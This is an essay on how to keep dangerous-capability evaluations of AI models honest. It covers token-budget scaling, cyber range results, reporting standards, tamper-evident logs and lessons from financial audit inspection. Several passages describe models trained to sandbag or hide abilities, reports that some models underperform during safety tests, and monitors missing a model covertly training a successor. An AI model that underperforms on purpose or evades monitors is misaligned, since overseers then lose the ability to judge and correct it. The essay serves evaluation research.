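The last row would embarrass Pell. An attempt at the network costs about $600, so one with twice the token limit might cost $1,200, and the leftover money would have paid for twelve of these longer attempts. The model might have failed all twelve, but anyone with the record could do this calculation and ask why Pell didn't run them.

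The network's guidance doesn't call for evaluators to log expert hours or explain why they stopped testing. Hours are easy to pad, so leaving them out may do little harm. Leaving out the reason for stopping seems more serious, because that reason shows whether testers gave up while they still had promising things to try.

The guidance does address the opposite error, overstating what a model can do. If testers keep adjusting instructions until the model passes particular tasks, the score reflects those tasks and not the general ability. The guidance suggests exploring with two to five tasks, tuning on 70–80% of the set, and keeping the rest for the final score. Pell could divide its thirty-nine pieces of an attack this way, but it has only one complete network. On that task, any success would matter, however much tuning it took, as long as the testers hadn't given the model the answer.

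### When scores are still rising at the end of a test

A score at one token budget shows little about how the model would have scored with a larger one. Evaluators can plot scores against budgets without running a separate test for each budget. They give every attempt a large budget and record how many tokens each success took. An attempt that succeeded after 12 million tokens counts as a success at any budget of 12 million or more and as a failure at smaller ones. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

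The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular plotted such curves for AI models released up to November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. AISI gave each attempt up to 50 million tokens. The models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the models couldn't solve those tasks.

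Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. If *S*₀ is the success rate at budget *B*₀, and each doubling adds *k* points, the rate at budget *B* is

*S*(*B*) = *S*₀ + *k* · log₂(*B*/*B*₀)

AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. The token budget doubles 4.6 times between those two points, and each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. At that rate, the model would succeed about 16% of the time with 8 million tokens and would need about 660 million to reach 50%. The gain per doubling must eventually shrink, because no success rate can exceed 100%.

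Individual long attempts were cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and never more than $60. Most of Irregular's attempts cost $20 or less, although some hard tasks came close to $100. The total cost rises because evaluators need many tasks and several attempts at each. An evaluator with little money could still run a few very long attempts at the hardest tasks to see whether results have stopped improving with more tokens.

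A flat curve is reassuring only if the set-up works. A model that refuses every task, or whose tools are broken, produces a curve that is flat at zero. Poor tools can also flatten a curve at a higher score. AISI used software that condensed the earlier part of each attempt so that the model could keep track of it. An agent without such help might forget what it had tried and waste the extra tokens repeating it, so its curve would level off well below its real ability. The curve measures how thoroughly evaluators explored one method, not what a different method would have achieved, which Pell should have found out in the third week.

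Irregular proposes a related measure, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. It is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail. AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget without overspending. This is a sensible way to estimate what an attack would cost someone trying to save money, but an evaluator who tests no further can underestimate the danger. Suppose attempts cost $2 and succeed 10% of the time at one budget, and cost $10 and succeed 20% of the time at a larger one. Each success costs $20 at the first budget and $50 at the second. An evaluator who chose the smaller budget would report a 10% success rate, although a determined attacker could easily afford the larger one.

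The evidence for steady gains comes mainly from cyber tasks, and AISI notes that METR's results suggest such gains may not continue for all software engineering. Outside cyber tasks, EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports that larger compute and data budgets raised the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on FrontierML, a machine-learning benchmark. An evaluator testing for help with biological weapons should therefore plot its own curve rather than assume a plateau or a steady rise.

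Comparisons between models need the same care. AISI has published curves for The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The curves show averages over ten runs per model, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run, so readers can see how extensively AISI tested each model. But equal budgets don't guarantee equal elicitation. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI said it might slightly underestimate open-weight models because it had not tuned them for its tests.

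### The December 2026 cyber range report

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated network for testing attacks). *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the design had passed a security review and that the builders planted no route into the network. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

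OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed |
| Median time to solve | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 |

Readers can use these details to judge how much effort a test needs. Constantin reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in model usage. An evaluator who capped each run at five hours would have recorded no successes for GPT-6.2 Astra, and might have reported that the model couldn't break into a hardened network. At $168 a run, a twelve-run test would cost about $2,000, so expense would be a weak excuse for stopping at five hours.

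A record has to account for every attempt, including those left out of the results. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem halted GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Leaving that run out of the success rate is reasonable. But an evaluator could use the same explanation to discard inconvenient runs, so readers need to know how many runs were discarded and why.

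AISI also disclosed a setup error that gave the models more starting access than it had intended. This could make the attack look easier than it would be from outside, depending on how much the successful runs relied on the extra access, which the transcripts can show. Admitting the error exposes AISI to criticism, but it also makes the rest of the record more believable. If principals punish evaluators for every error they admit, evaluators will report fewer errors and principals will learn less from the records.

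The successes also make GPT-5.6 Sol's failures easier to interpret. Two other models got through the same network, so the range was possible to complete and its basic tools worked. Sol may still have needed different instructions or more time, so its failures don't prove that it lacked the ability. Pell could check its own network in the same way, by having a stronger model or a human expert break into it before testing Tamarind-5.

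AISI disclosed that it switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards engaged. Constantin adds that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. Whether the result applies to the released model depends on what OpenAI changed afterward.

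A perfect score is also a lower bound. If a model solves a range every time, the range can't show how well the model would do against harder networks.

### Practicing on models with a known hidden ability

A curve shows how far one method went. To test how good the method is, researchers hide a known ability in a model and see how much of it an evaluator can recover.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good examples of the hidden skill was often enough to make the models use it without the password. When the researchers had no examples and could only grade the models' answers, reinforcement learning still often worked.

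*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) hid models' abilities with a method that is harder to undo. Better prompts could still restore the abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only further training could restore them on a programming task. If Pell had used only prompts on both, it would have done well on the first but might have concluded from the second that the model couldn't program.

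The evaluator's success can be expressed as the share of the hidden ability it recovered:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − score while locked) / (score with the password − score while locked)

A model might score 10% while locked and 60% with the password. If Pell's prompts raise the locked score to 25%, Pell has recovered 15 of the 50 hidden points, or 30%. If further training raises the score to 55%, Pell has recovered 90%. A record for a real evaluation could then state what share the same team, using the same methods, recovered from a locked model.

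Further training can also teach a model something new, which an evaluator may mistake for a hidden ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), an AISI-led study, one team trained some models to underperform deliberately and another tried to identify them. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored the underperforming models' full ability, but it sometimes also improved the other models. A fair practice test therefore needs to include some models that really are weak, without telling the evaluator which they are. If there were no weak models, an evaluator could get a perfect score by reporting a hidden ability in every model.

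Practice results are only a rough guide to real tests. A password-locked model can do the task easily once given the password, while a model that fails a long network attack may have every necessary skill and still struggle to combine them over many hours. Pell might recover 90% of a locked ability and still miss most of what better tools would reveal in Tamarind-5. Testers may also work harder on a practice model if they recognize it as an exam. But recovering only a small share would be a clear warning, because an evaluator that can't find a deliberately hidden ability gives little reassurance when it finds nothing in a new model.

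Researchers have trained models to underperform deliberately, but this behavior is no longer limited to those models. The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report points to evidence that some models are starting to underperform during safety tests, according to the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026).

### What the reporting standards ask for

STREAM (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for what developers should disclose when they publish test results, initially for chemical and biological dangers. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and includes a three-page template with worked examples. It covers how developers elicited a model's abilities, built the test and interpreted the results. Because it directly addresses dangerous capabilities, it is the closest of these standards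 to what Pell's readers need, but a developer can fill in the public template without giving anyone the underlying logs.

The US standards agency, NIST, takes a broader approach in its draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests of language models whether or not the ability being tested is dangerous. The draft calls elicitation "performance optimization". A February 2026 NIST notice, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, said that the draft was open for public comment and that the international network's early consensus reflected much of the agency's own work.

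The July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the NIST draft and covers elicitation in more detail, because it is meant for outside evaluators. It is narrower than Pell would like, covering existing tests that software can grade but not tests of AI agents, attempts to break safeguards, or the interpretation of results. The network says that many of the practices also apply to agents, but a network attack raises extra questions about tools and long runs, and the guidance refers readers elsewhere for those. The members planned to turn to agents after launching the guidance in Seoul, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

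The network hasn't settled which parts of the record a small evaluator could skip. According to AISI's summary, the French institute advises evaluators to start from the decision the test will inform, run light tests first, and go deeper where those show a signal. That saves money, but it could also give a careless evaluator a respectable reason to stop as soon as a light test finds nothing.

The Evals-consensus initiative is trying to find out what the field agrees on. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's views. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* describes a preregistered protocol with participants from government, universities, industry and evaluation practice. If experts agree on what a record should contain, evaluators will find it harder to call an entry unreasonable. But agreement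 doesn't show that the entry helps anyone find dangers, and testing that would require something like the practice models.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) automatically fill in as much of a standard record as they can from existing reports, because they worry that long forms duplicate effort and that few people complete them. This saves labor but makes the cards less useful for process accountability. The cards directly include only items likely to appear in published material, and leave decisions such as pilot runs and changes made during testing to other records. A card could therefore show Pell's final settings and score without showing what happened in the third week.

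None of these standards requires evaluators to publish everything. Canada's AI safety institute argues for maximum transparency about purpose and method, while withholding details that could help an attacker or leak test questions into training data. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department, ISED, describes the aim as giving readers enough information to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. Pell could publish its token limits, number of attempts and reason for stopping without revealing any working attack. The full transcripts would go only to an inspector.

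### How much developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared the elicitation methods that eight AI developers had made public by November 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each described some. The comparison lists none for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

Even the reports from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI left gaps. Google reported 10 to 50 attempts per task in its cyber tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 50 in tests of deceptive behavior. Anthropic reported using flexible token limits, extended reasoning and revised prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with helpful-only versions for tests on biological and similar weapons. OpenAI gave its number of attempts at some cyber tests of GPT-5. It also said that it used helpful-only versions, special tools and prompting where relevant, but it didn't say which tests it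 used each of them in, so a reader couldn't tell whether a particular low score came from a model that refused.

Those models are more than a year old. The comparison measures what outsiders could check, so a developer that disclosed nothing may still have tested carefully.

Reuel and colleagues looked at far more tests in less depth, collecting more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. About 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Where a developer and an outsider both reported on the same test, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. The database mostly covers ordinary benchmarks, so it is only weak evidence about dangerous capability evaluations, and a setting missing from public sources may still be recorded privately. But when several organizations published scores on the same measure, the scores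 differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Without the settings, readers can't tell whether the disagreement comes from the models, the elicitation or a mistake.

Token limits would be an easy record to start with. AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, and notes that only some organizations do. Publishing these limits takes one line and gives an attacker nothing useful. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that in February 2026 the international network's members still disagreed about how flexible a report template should be, but a line for these limits would fit into any template.

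### Complete, authentic and well judged

Even if Pell hands over a record with every row of the table filled in, a reader still has to check whether it includes everything Pell did, whether it is genuine, and whether the testers made sensible choices. A record can pass any one of these checks and fail the others. For example, a genuine log may leave out a whole week, and a log that is both genuine and complete may describe four weeks of foolish work.

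Completeness matters because an evaluator can mislead readers even when every entry is true. Suppose Tamarind-5 succeeds in 10% of network attacks. The chance that all ten attempts in a batch fail is about 35%. If Pell quietly runs three batches and reports only the one it prefers, the chance that it can report ten failures, all with real transcripts, rises to about 72%.

Registering a plan in advance makes this harder. Pell could write down that it will make ten attempts and have an outside service timestamp the plan. It could no longer pretend that the third batch was the only one it had planned. Pell could still run the extra batches in secret, so someone also needs an independent check on the number of attempts, such as the token records of Tamarind, which hosts the model. If Pell's log accounts for 400 attempts and those records show enough use for 420, someone should ask about the other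 twenty. Tamarind might not ask, because it also wants a reassuring result.

Authenticity is easier to protect. A cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short code, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different code. Pell's software could link its log entries by computing a code for each one from the entry itself and the previous code:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Changing the fifth entry changes the fifth code and every code after it. If Pell sends the latest code to an outsider each evening, it can't rewrite Monday's failures on Friday undetected. A digital signature also proves which key approved an entry, and so which person or machine was responsible for it. Neither method stops Pell from inventing an entry and signing it immediately.

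Special hardware can make some records harder to fake. A chip with a secret key built in by its manufacturer can measure the program and model it has loaded and sign a statement of what it ran. With such attested hardware, a reader could check that a particular version of Pell's test ran on a particular copy of Tamarind-5 and produced a particular transcript. It would also help evaluators notice when a provider serves a degraded version of a model, a problem described by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The check depends on the chip being secure, and researchers have broken several systems of this kind. It also covers only what happens on that chip, so runs on another machine leave no trace unless every copy of the model has to run on attested hardware.

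| | Is the record complete? | Is it authentic? | Does it show good judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside timestamps | Can expose departures from a plan filed in advance | Show that an entry existed by a certain time | Can show that a prediction came before the result |
| Signed and linked logs | Reveal deletions from the log, but not work that never entered it | Reveal later changes and identify the signer | No |
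| Attested hardware | Can count every run on that hardware | Ties a transcript to a particular program and model | No |

All three mostly fail to capture human work. Software can show that a tester had a transcript open for twenty minutes, but not that the tester was reading it. AI readers leave better records, but a record that an AI read a transcript doesn't prove it noticed the problems there. In a controlled study covered in EconoTimes' report on larger budgets, AI monitors reading transcripts missed some cases in which a model was covertly training a successor.

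To show judgment, testers have to write down reasons that someone else can dispute. Before each new method, Pell's testers could note which failed attempt prompted it, what they expected to happen, and what result would make them abandon it. An outside timestamp would prove that they wrote the prediction before seeing the result. An entry might read, "Two attacks ran out of tokens after stealing an administrator's password, so we doubled the limit and expect at least one to finish." A careless team could invent such an entry, but it would have to read the transcripts first to make the entry match them.

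## Can an inspector judge an evaluation from its working papers?

Even an honest and detailed record does little good unless a competent outsider reads it. In financial auditing, an auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on them. The auditor's working papers record what the team tested, how, who did the work and what they concluded. A public inspector has read such papers since the early 2000s. Readers of a clean audit opinion, much like readers of Pell's finding on Tamarind-5, learn that a search turned up nothing seriously wrong, but not how hard anyone looked.

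American audit firms used to review one another. In 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

### How the PCAOB reads a file

The PCAOB inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies and every three years if they audit fewer, according to Thomson Reuters. Inspectors review only a sample of each firm's audits, picking many because they look risky and some at random, and concentrate on the parts where mistakes are most likely, such as revenue. The firm can't influence the choice. Instead of repeating the audit, inspectors read the working papers and question the audit team to judge whether it had enough evidence for its opinion on the day it signed.

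*AS 1215*, the PCAOB's standard for audit documentation, requires working papers to set out the procedures, evidence and conclusions, and to show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job must be able to understand the work from the file. Auditors must also keep evidence that contradicts their final conclusion. Once the file is closed, they may not delete anything, but they may add to it if they record the date, the preparer's name and the reason. In its notes on the standard, the PCAOB explains that ticking and initialing completed steps is not enough and that auditors should back them up with proper documentation.

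Parts of Pell's file would fail this test. A stranger who knew network security could follow the ten attempts and the repair to the tools, but couldn't learn why Pell stopped with $15,000 unspent. The rule on contradictory evidence would probably help that stranger most. Two attacks nearly succeeded before running out of tokens, which counts against a finding of "no evidence". The rule would require Pell to point them out and explain why they didn't change its conclusion, instead of leaving them among 400 transcripts.

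### What a deficiency does and doesn't show

The most serious findings go into Part I.A of an inspection report, which covers audits where the inspectors believe the firm didn't have enough evidence for its opinion. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) put three of 64 audits there. It cautions that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts are materially wrong, unless it has found the opinion to be incorrect.

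The same would be true of an AI evaluation. Suppose, as in the earlier bounty example, that one model in twenty has a dangerous capability, and a careful team finds it 80% of the time and a careless team 20%. After a reassuring verdict, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 1% if the team was careful and 4% if it was careless. An inspector who correctly faults the careless team's file has no grounds for calling the model dangerous, since it is harmless 96% of the time. But the remaining risk is four times as high as it would be after careful testing, which is a good reason to test again.

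Auditors can often do the missing work after an inspection, and occasionally the company then has to correct its accounts. Pell could likewise run its twelve longer attempts if Tamarind still gave it access to the helpful-only model.

Inspectors also look for weaknesses in how a firm manages the quality of all its audits, but the public may never hear of them. The PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on KPMG that the law lets it publish these criticisms only if the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems quickly. It also means that a client choosing between two firms can't tell which had a problem to fix.

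### Falling deficiency rates at a weakened regulator

Inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 8% of the audits they reviewed at the Big Four accounting firms in 2025, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023, according to Flook (2026). Deloitte and Ernst & Young each had a rate of 5%, PricewaterhouseCoopers 9% and KPMG 13%. The rates at the next two firms were much higher, at 33% for Grant Thornton and 34% for BDO. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB reported a rate of 39% in 2024, down from 46% in 2023.

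Ernst & Young's deficient audits fell especially sharply, from 18 of 64 to three of 64, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. The combined rate for the two years was about 16%. If that had been the true rate in both years, a fall this large would happen by chance about once in 6,000 tries. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) gives the same figure, and one in 14,000 for the Big Four together. It concludes that something specific must have changed, which could have been the audits, the inspectors' methods or the regulator's attitude.

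The regulator certainly changed. Its chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025, and *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms* (Ellis, 2026) describes new leadership and a smaller budget under deregulatory pressure from the Trump administration. In June 2026, the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment* (2026) sought views on proposed changes to its standard for firms' quality control.

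Leniency can't fully explain the results. The Big Four's rate had already fallen in the 2024 inspections, before Williams left, and in 2025 inspectors still faulted a third of the audits they reviewed at BDO and Grant Thornton. They also faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they selected, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). But inspectors may still have been more lenient with the largest firms. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, also warns that results may not be comparable between firms or years, because inspectors select particular engagements and risk areas.

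An inspectorate for AI evaluators would have the same difficulty interpreting a fall in its deficiency rate. It could check whether its standards had changed by having inspectors regrade a few old files each year without knowing the earlier grades. If the files got better grades the second time, the inspectors had become more lenient.

### Does inspection make audits better?

Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of companies listed in the United States, some based in countries that let the PCAOB inspect them and others in countries that refused. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated profits. Researchers can check such warnings against later bankruptcies and look for manipulation in published accounts. They have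 no list of disasters to check an AI evaluator's warnings against, so an evaluator that starts giving more warnings may only have become more cautious.

DeFond and Lennox (2017) studied how audit firms responded when inspectors criticized their audits of clients' internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate. Firms in which inspectors found more deficiencies later issued more adverse opinions on controls. The increase came among clients whose accounts contained misstatements, which suggests that auditors had become better at spotting bad controls, not just harsher. This test depends on restatements, a company's public corrections of its accounts. AI testing has no equivalent. Someone may later demonstrate a capability that an evaluator missed, but nobody is obliged to look for it or to withdraw the original report.

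Aobdia (2018) used confidential data on individual inspections and found that auditors worked harder after inspectors faulted an audit, including on audits of other clients. Aobdia (2019) compared inspectors' grades with about fifteen common academic measures of audit quality. Only a few correlated with the grades, including whether the company later had to restate its accounts. The link to restatements is the most useful result here because it connects a judgment about process to an error that later came to light. An AI inspectorate could count an evaluator's extra hours after a bad inspection, but it couldn't yet show that its grades predict missed dangers. It could partly test this with practice models whose hidden abilities it already knows.

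Gao and colleagues report that the benefits of inspection vary with the firm, the client and the aspect of quality being measured. In one study they cite, the improvement came mainly at the largest firms. Others suggest that inspection burdens small firms and leads some to stop auditing public companies. Losing evaluators in this way would matter more in AI testing, which has few of them.

### How auditors have defeated inspectors

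An inspector who relies on working papers needs them to be genuine. In May 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, permanently barred the Colorado audit firm BF Borgers and its owner from practicing before it. The SEC found that staff had copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and passed them off as new. The files documented planning meetings and reviews that had never happened. The fraud affected more than 1,500 filings by public companies, and the firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million.

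KPMG's British firm deceived inspectors in a different way. It had audited Carillion, a large construction and services company that collapsed in January 2018. When the UK's audit regulator inspected an earlier Carillion audit, members of the KPMG team gave the inspectors false documents, including minutes they had written after the meetings and presented as records from the time. KPMG discovered and reported this. In 2022 a tribunal fined the firm £14.4 million for misleading inspectors over Carillion and another client.

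In the United States, KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff improved the working papers for those audits before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019, partly for this and partly because its auditors had cheated on training exams.

The technical safeguards for logs would have caught only some of this. Timestamps from an outside service would have exposed the Carillion minutes, which KPMG staff wrote too late, but not the fresh copies that BF Borgers staff made at about the right time. To catch the copies, an inspector would have had to notice that this year's file was nearly identical to last year's, or ask the client whether the meetings had happened. For Pell, Tamarind's token records would be a similar check.

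Neither safeguard works against a leaked list, because KPMG's staff were improving genuine files. If inspectors read one file in ten and Pell doesn't know which, it has to treat every file as one they might read. But if Pell knows, it can take care over that file and neglect the other nine, and the inspection will overstate the quality of the ten as a whole. The best defenses are to choose files late and at random, tell as few people as possible which were chosen, and close the files early. The PCAOB has since cut the time auditors have to assemble a final file from 45 days to 14, according to the Federal Register (2024), which leaves less time for such improvements.

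The Center for Audit Quality's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2016 Auditing Cycle* (2016) describes an alert that PCAOB staff issued in April 2016 about auditors improperly altering documents in connection with inspections. KPMG staff were using leaked lists at around the same time.

AI testing is a small field in which people move easily between evaluators and developers, and an inspectorate would have to recruit from the same pool. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed that one member of its team at Anthropic had discussed a job there and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period for anyone who moves from the industry to auditing it, or from auditing it to the industry.

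### When an expert's judgment beats a fixed plan

Gao and colleagues model the choice between peer reviewers and inspectors. Peer reviewers know the work well but tend to decide how closely to check a report only after they see it. Inspectors may know less but can commit in advance to a set amount of checking.

In the model, half of all projects are bad. An auditor who makes an effort catches a bad project with probability β, at a cost of ½*k*β². If the auditor gives a clean opinion, a checker can spend ½*ca*² to have a probability *a* of uncovering the truth. If the check shows that the project was bad, the auditor loses *L* and investors are spared a loss of *I*. The auditor's best effort is

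β = ½ · (*L*/*k*) · *a*

so the auditor works harder when a check is more likely to expose a failure. A peer reviewer decides after seeing the clean opinion, and chooses

*a* = (*I*/*c*) · *P*

where *P* is the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the project is bad. Clean opinions are usually right, so without other information *P* is low and the reviewer checks little. Auditors expect this and make less effort. An inspector can promise more checking than will seem worthwhile once the clean opinion arrives, and the promise itself makes auditors work harder.

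A reviewer who can often tell a bad audit from a good one can save their effort for the suspicious cases. This takes less work and also deters careless auditors more.

This example applies the model to AI evaluation, with invented costs. A missed danger costs the public $1 million, and a check that uncovers it with probability *a* costs $1 million × *a*². A search that finds a danger with probability β costs the evaluator $250,000 × β², and the evaluator loses $400,000 if a check uncovers a danger it missed.

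| Who checks | Chance that the evaluator finds a danger | Chance that the check uncovers a missed danger | Dangerous models that pass both, per 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who can't tell good work from bad | 10% | 24% | 35 |
| Inspector committed in advance | 13% | 32% | 30 |
| Expert who always can | 20% | 50% | 20 |

Suppose the expert can sometimes tell for certain whether the verdict was wrong, and otherwise has no idea. With these numbers, expert review lets fewer dangerous models through than inspection does if the expert can tell at least about 31% of the time. Once the cost of checking is included, expert review is better if the expert can tell at least about 6% of the time, because an expert doesn't waste money on plainly harmless models. A regulator that cares mostly about catastrophe should therefore require experts who can tell more often than a regulator trying to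 keep total costs down would.

Gao and colleagues also find that inspection becomes relatively more attractive when checking is expensive or when auditors respond strongly to the threat of a penalty. Dangerous capability evaluations can be expensive to check, which favors inspection, but evaluators currently face little penalty for missing a danger, which favors experts.

The model leaves out fraud, since its auditors always report their findings honestly. The checker in the model also sometimes learns the truth, and the auditor is penalized only then. An inspector who only reads Pell's papers cannot establish that Tamarind-5 could have taken over the network, unless Pell recorded a success and hid it. The inspector could therefore penalize Pell for poor work but not for a wrong verdict. An inspector would need to rerun some of the tests to have the power that the model gives its checker.

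### How much an AI auditor can see

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits of a developer by how much confidence they can support. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine more of the company. At the highest level, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

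| Level | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The peak of current practice, and the recommended starting point for advanced AI generally |
| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the leading developers, with more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Not yet technically or organizationally feasible |

These levels mostly describe what the auditor can see and verify, so a team with AAL-2 access could still spend its third week tidying tables. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise", and they want policymakers to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB. The nonprofit could hold auditors accountable, for example by revoking their accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Auditors would follow a standard process, but they would choose their own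 methods and could change the scope when something unexpected came up.

Auditors have detailed standards for testing revenue or inventory, so a PCAOB inspector can point to a step that the team skipped. An inspector of AI evaluations would at first lack standards this detailed and would more often have to argue that a competent tester would have tried something else. Pell could reasonably disagree.

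### METR's review of the August risk report

METR has already judged an AI company's reasoning mainly from records. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a section on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's review of that section appeared in November. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

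According to the public version of the report, which Brinsa quotes, AI had sped up Anthropic's research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR could compare this with a private version, in which the company was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. It thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall figure was above two. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

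An inspector can make this kind of judgment without waiting for an outcome, because it concerns whether a statement fairly represented the evidence its authors had. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, but could still object to the wording and think it plausible that the models had crossed the early warning threshold.

This depended on access. About two weeks earlier, METR had published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers a different section of the same risk report. The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only a report can find gaps in its argument, but they can't check whether the company's data support it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions,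 and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR still needed considerable judgment to interpret the records in its companion assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic. Scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. In informal polls answered with emoji, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model had sped up their own work about twelvefold. Brinsa reports that METR gave this little weight because people can feel much faster while the company's models improve only somewhat faster. Most of METR's team settled on a factor of about two.

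The evidence also seems to have changed the minds of METR's team. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. That is mildly reassuring, because reviewers who only confirmed what they already believed would be little use as inspectors.

Anthropic still controlled what METR could inspect. It could decline individual requests, and midway through the inspection, it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR disclosed this, so readers at least know the check is missing.

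METR's public account would fail the AS 1215 standard, because an experienced outsider couldn't follow the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and the missing items include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster. Both points can be true, and PCAOB inspectors deal with a similar conflict by reading the confidential files themselves. A second team with the same access as METR could do the same here. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators.

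METR also had an easier question to answer than Pell. Anthropic's benchmark scores and training metrics already existed, so METR could ask for them and work out what they implied. Pell's file has no results for the longer attacks because its testers never ran them. An inspector can notice that the results are missing and ask why, but someone would have to run the attacks to find out whether they work.

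## Can repeating a random sample of evaluations expose poor work?

An inspector who suspects that Pell stopped too early can ask another team to test Tamarind-5 again. Repeating all or part of an evaluation to check it is called re-performance. What it can reveal depends on what the new team does.

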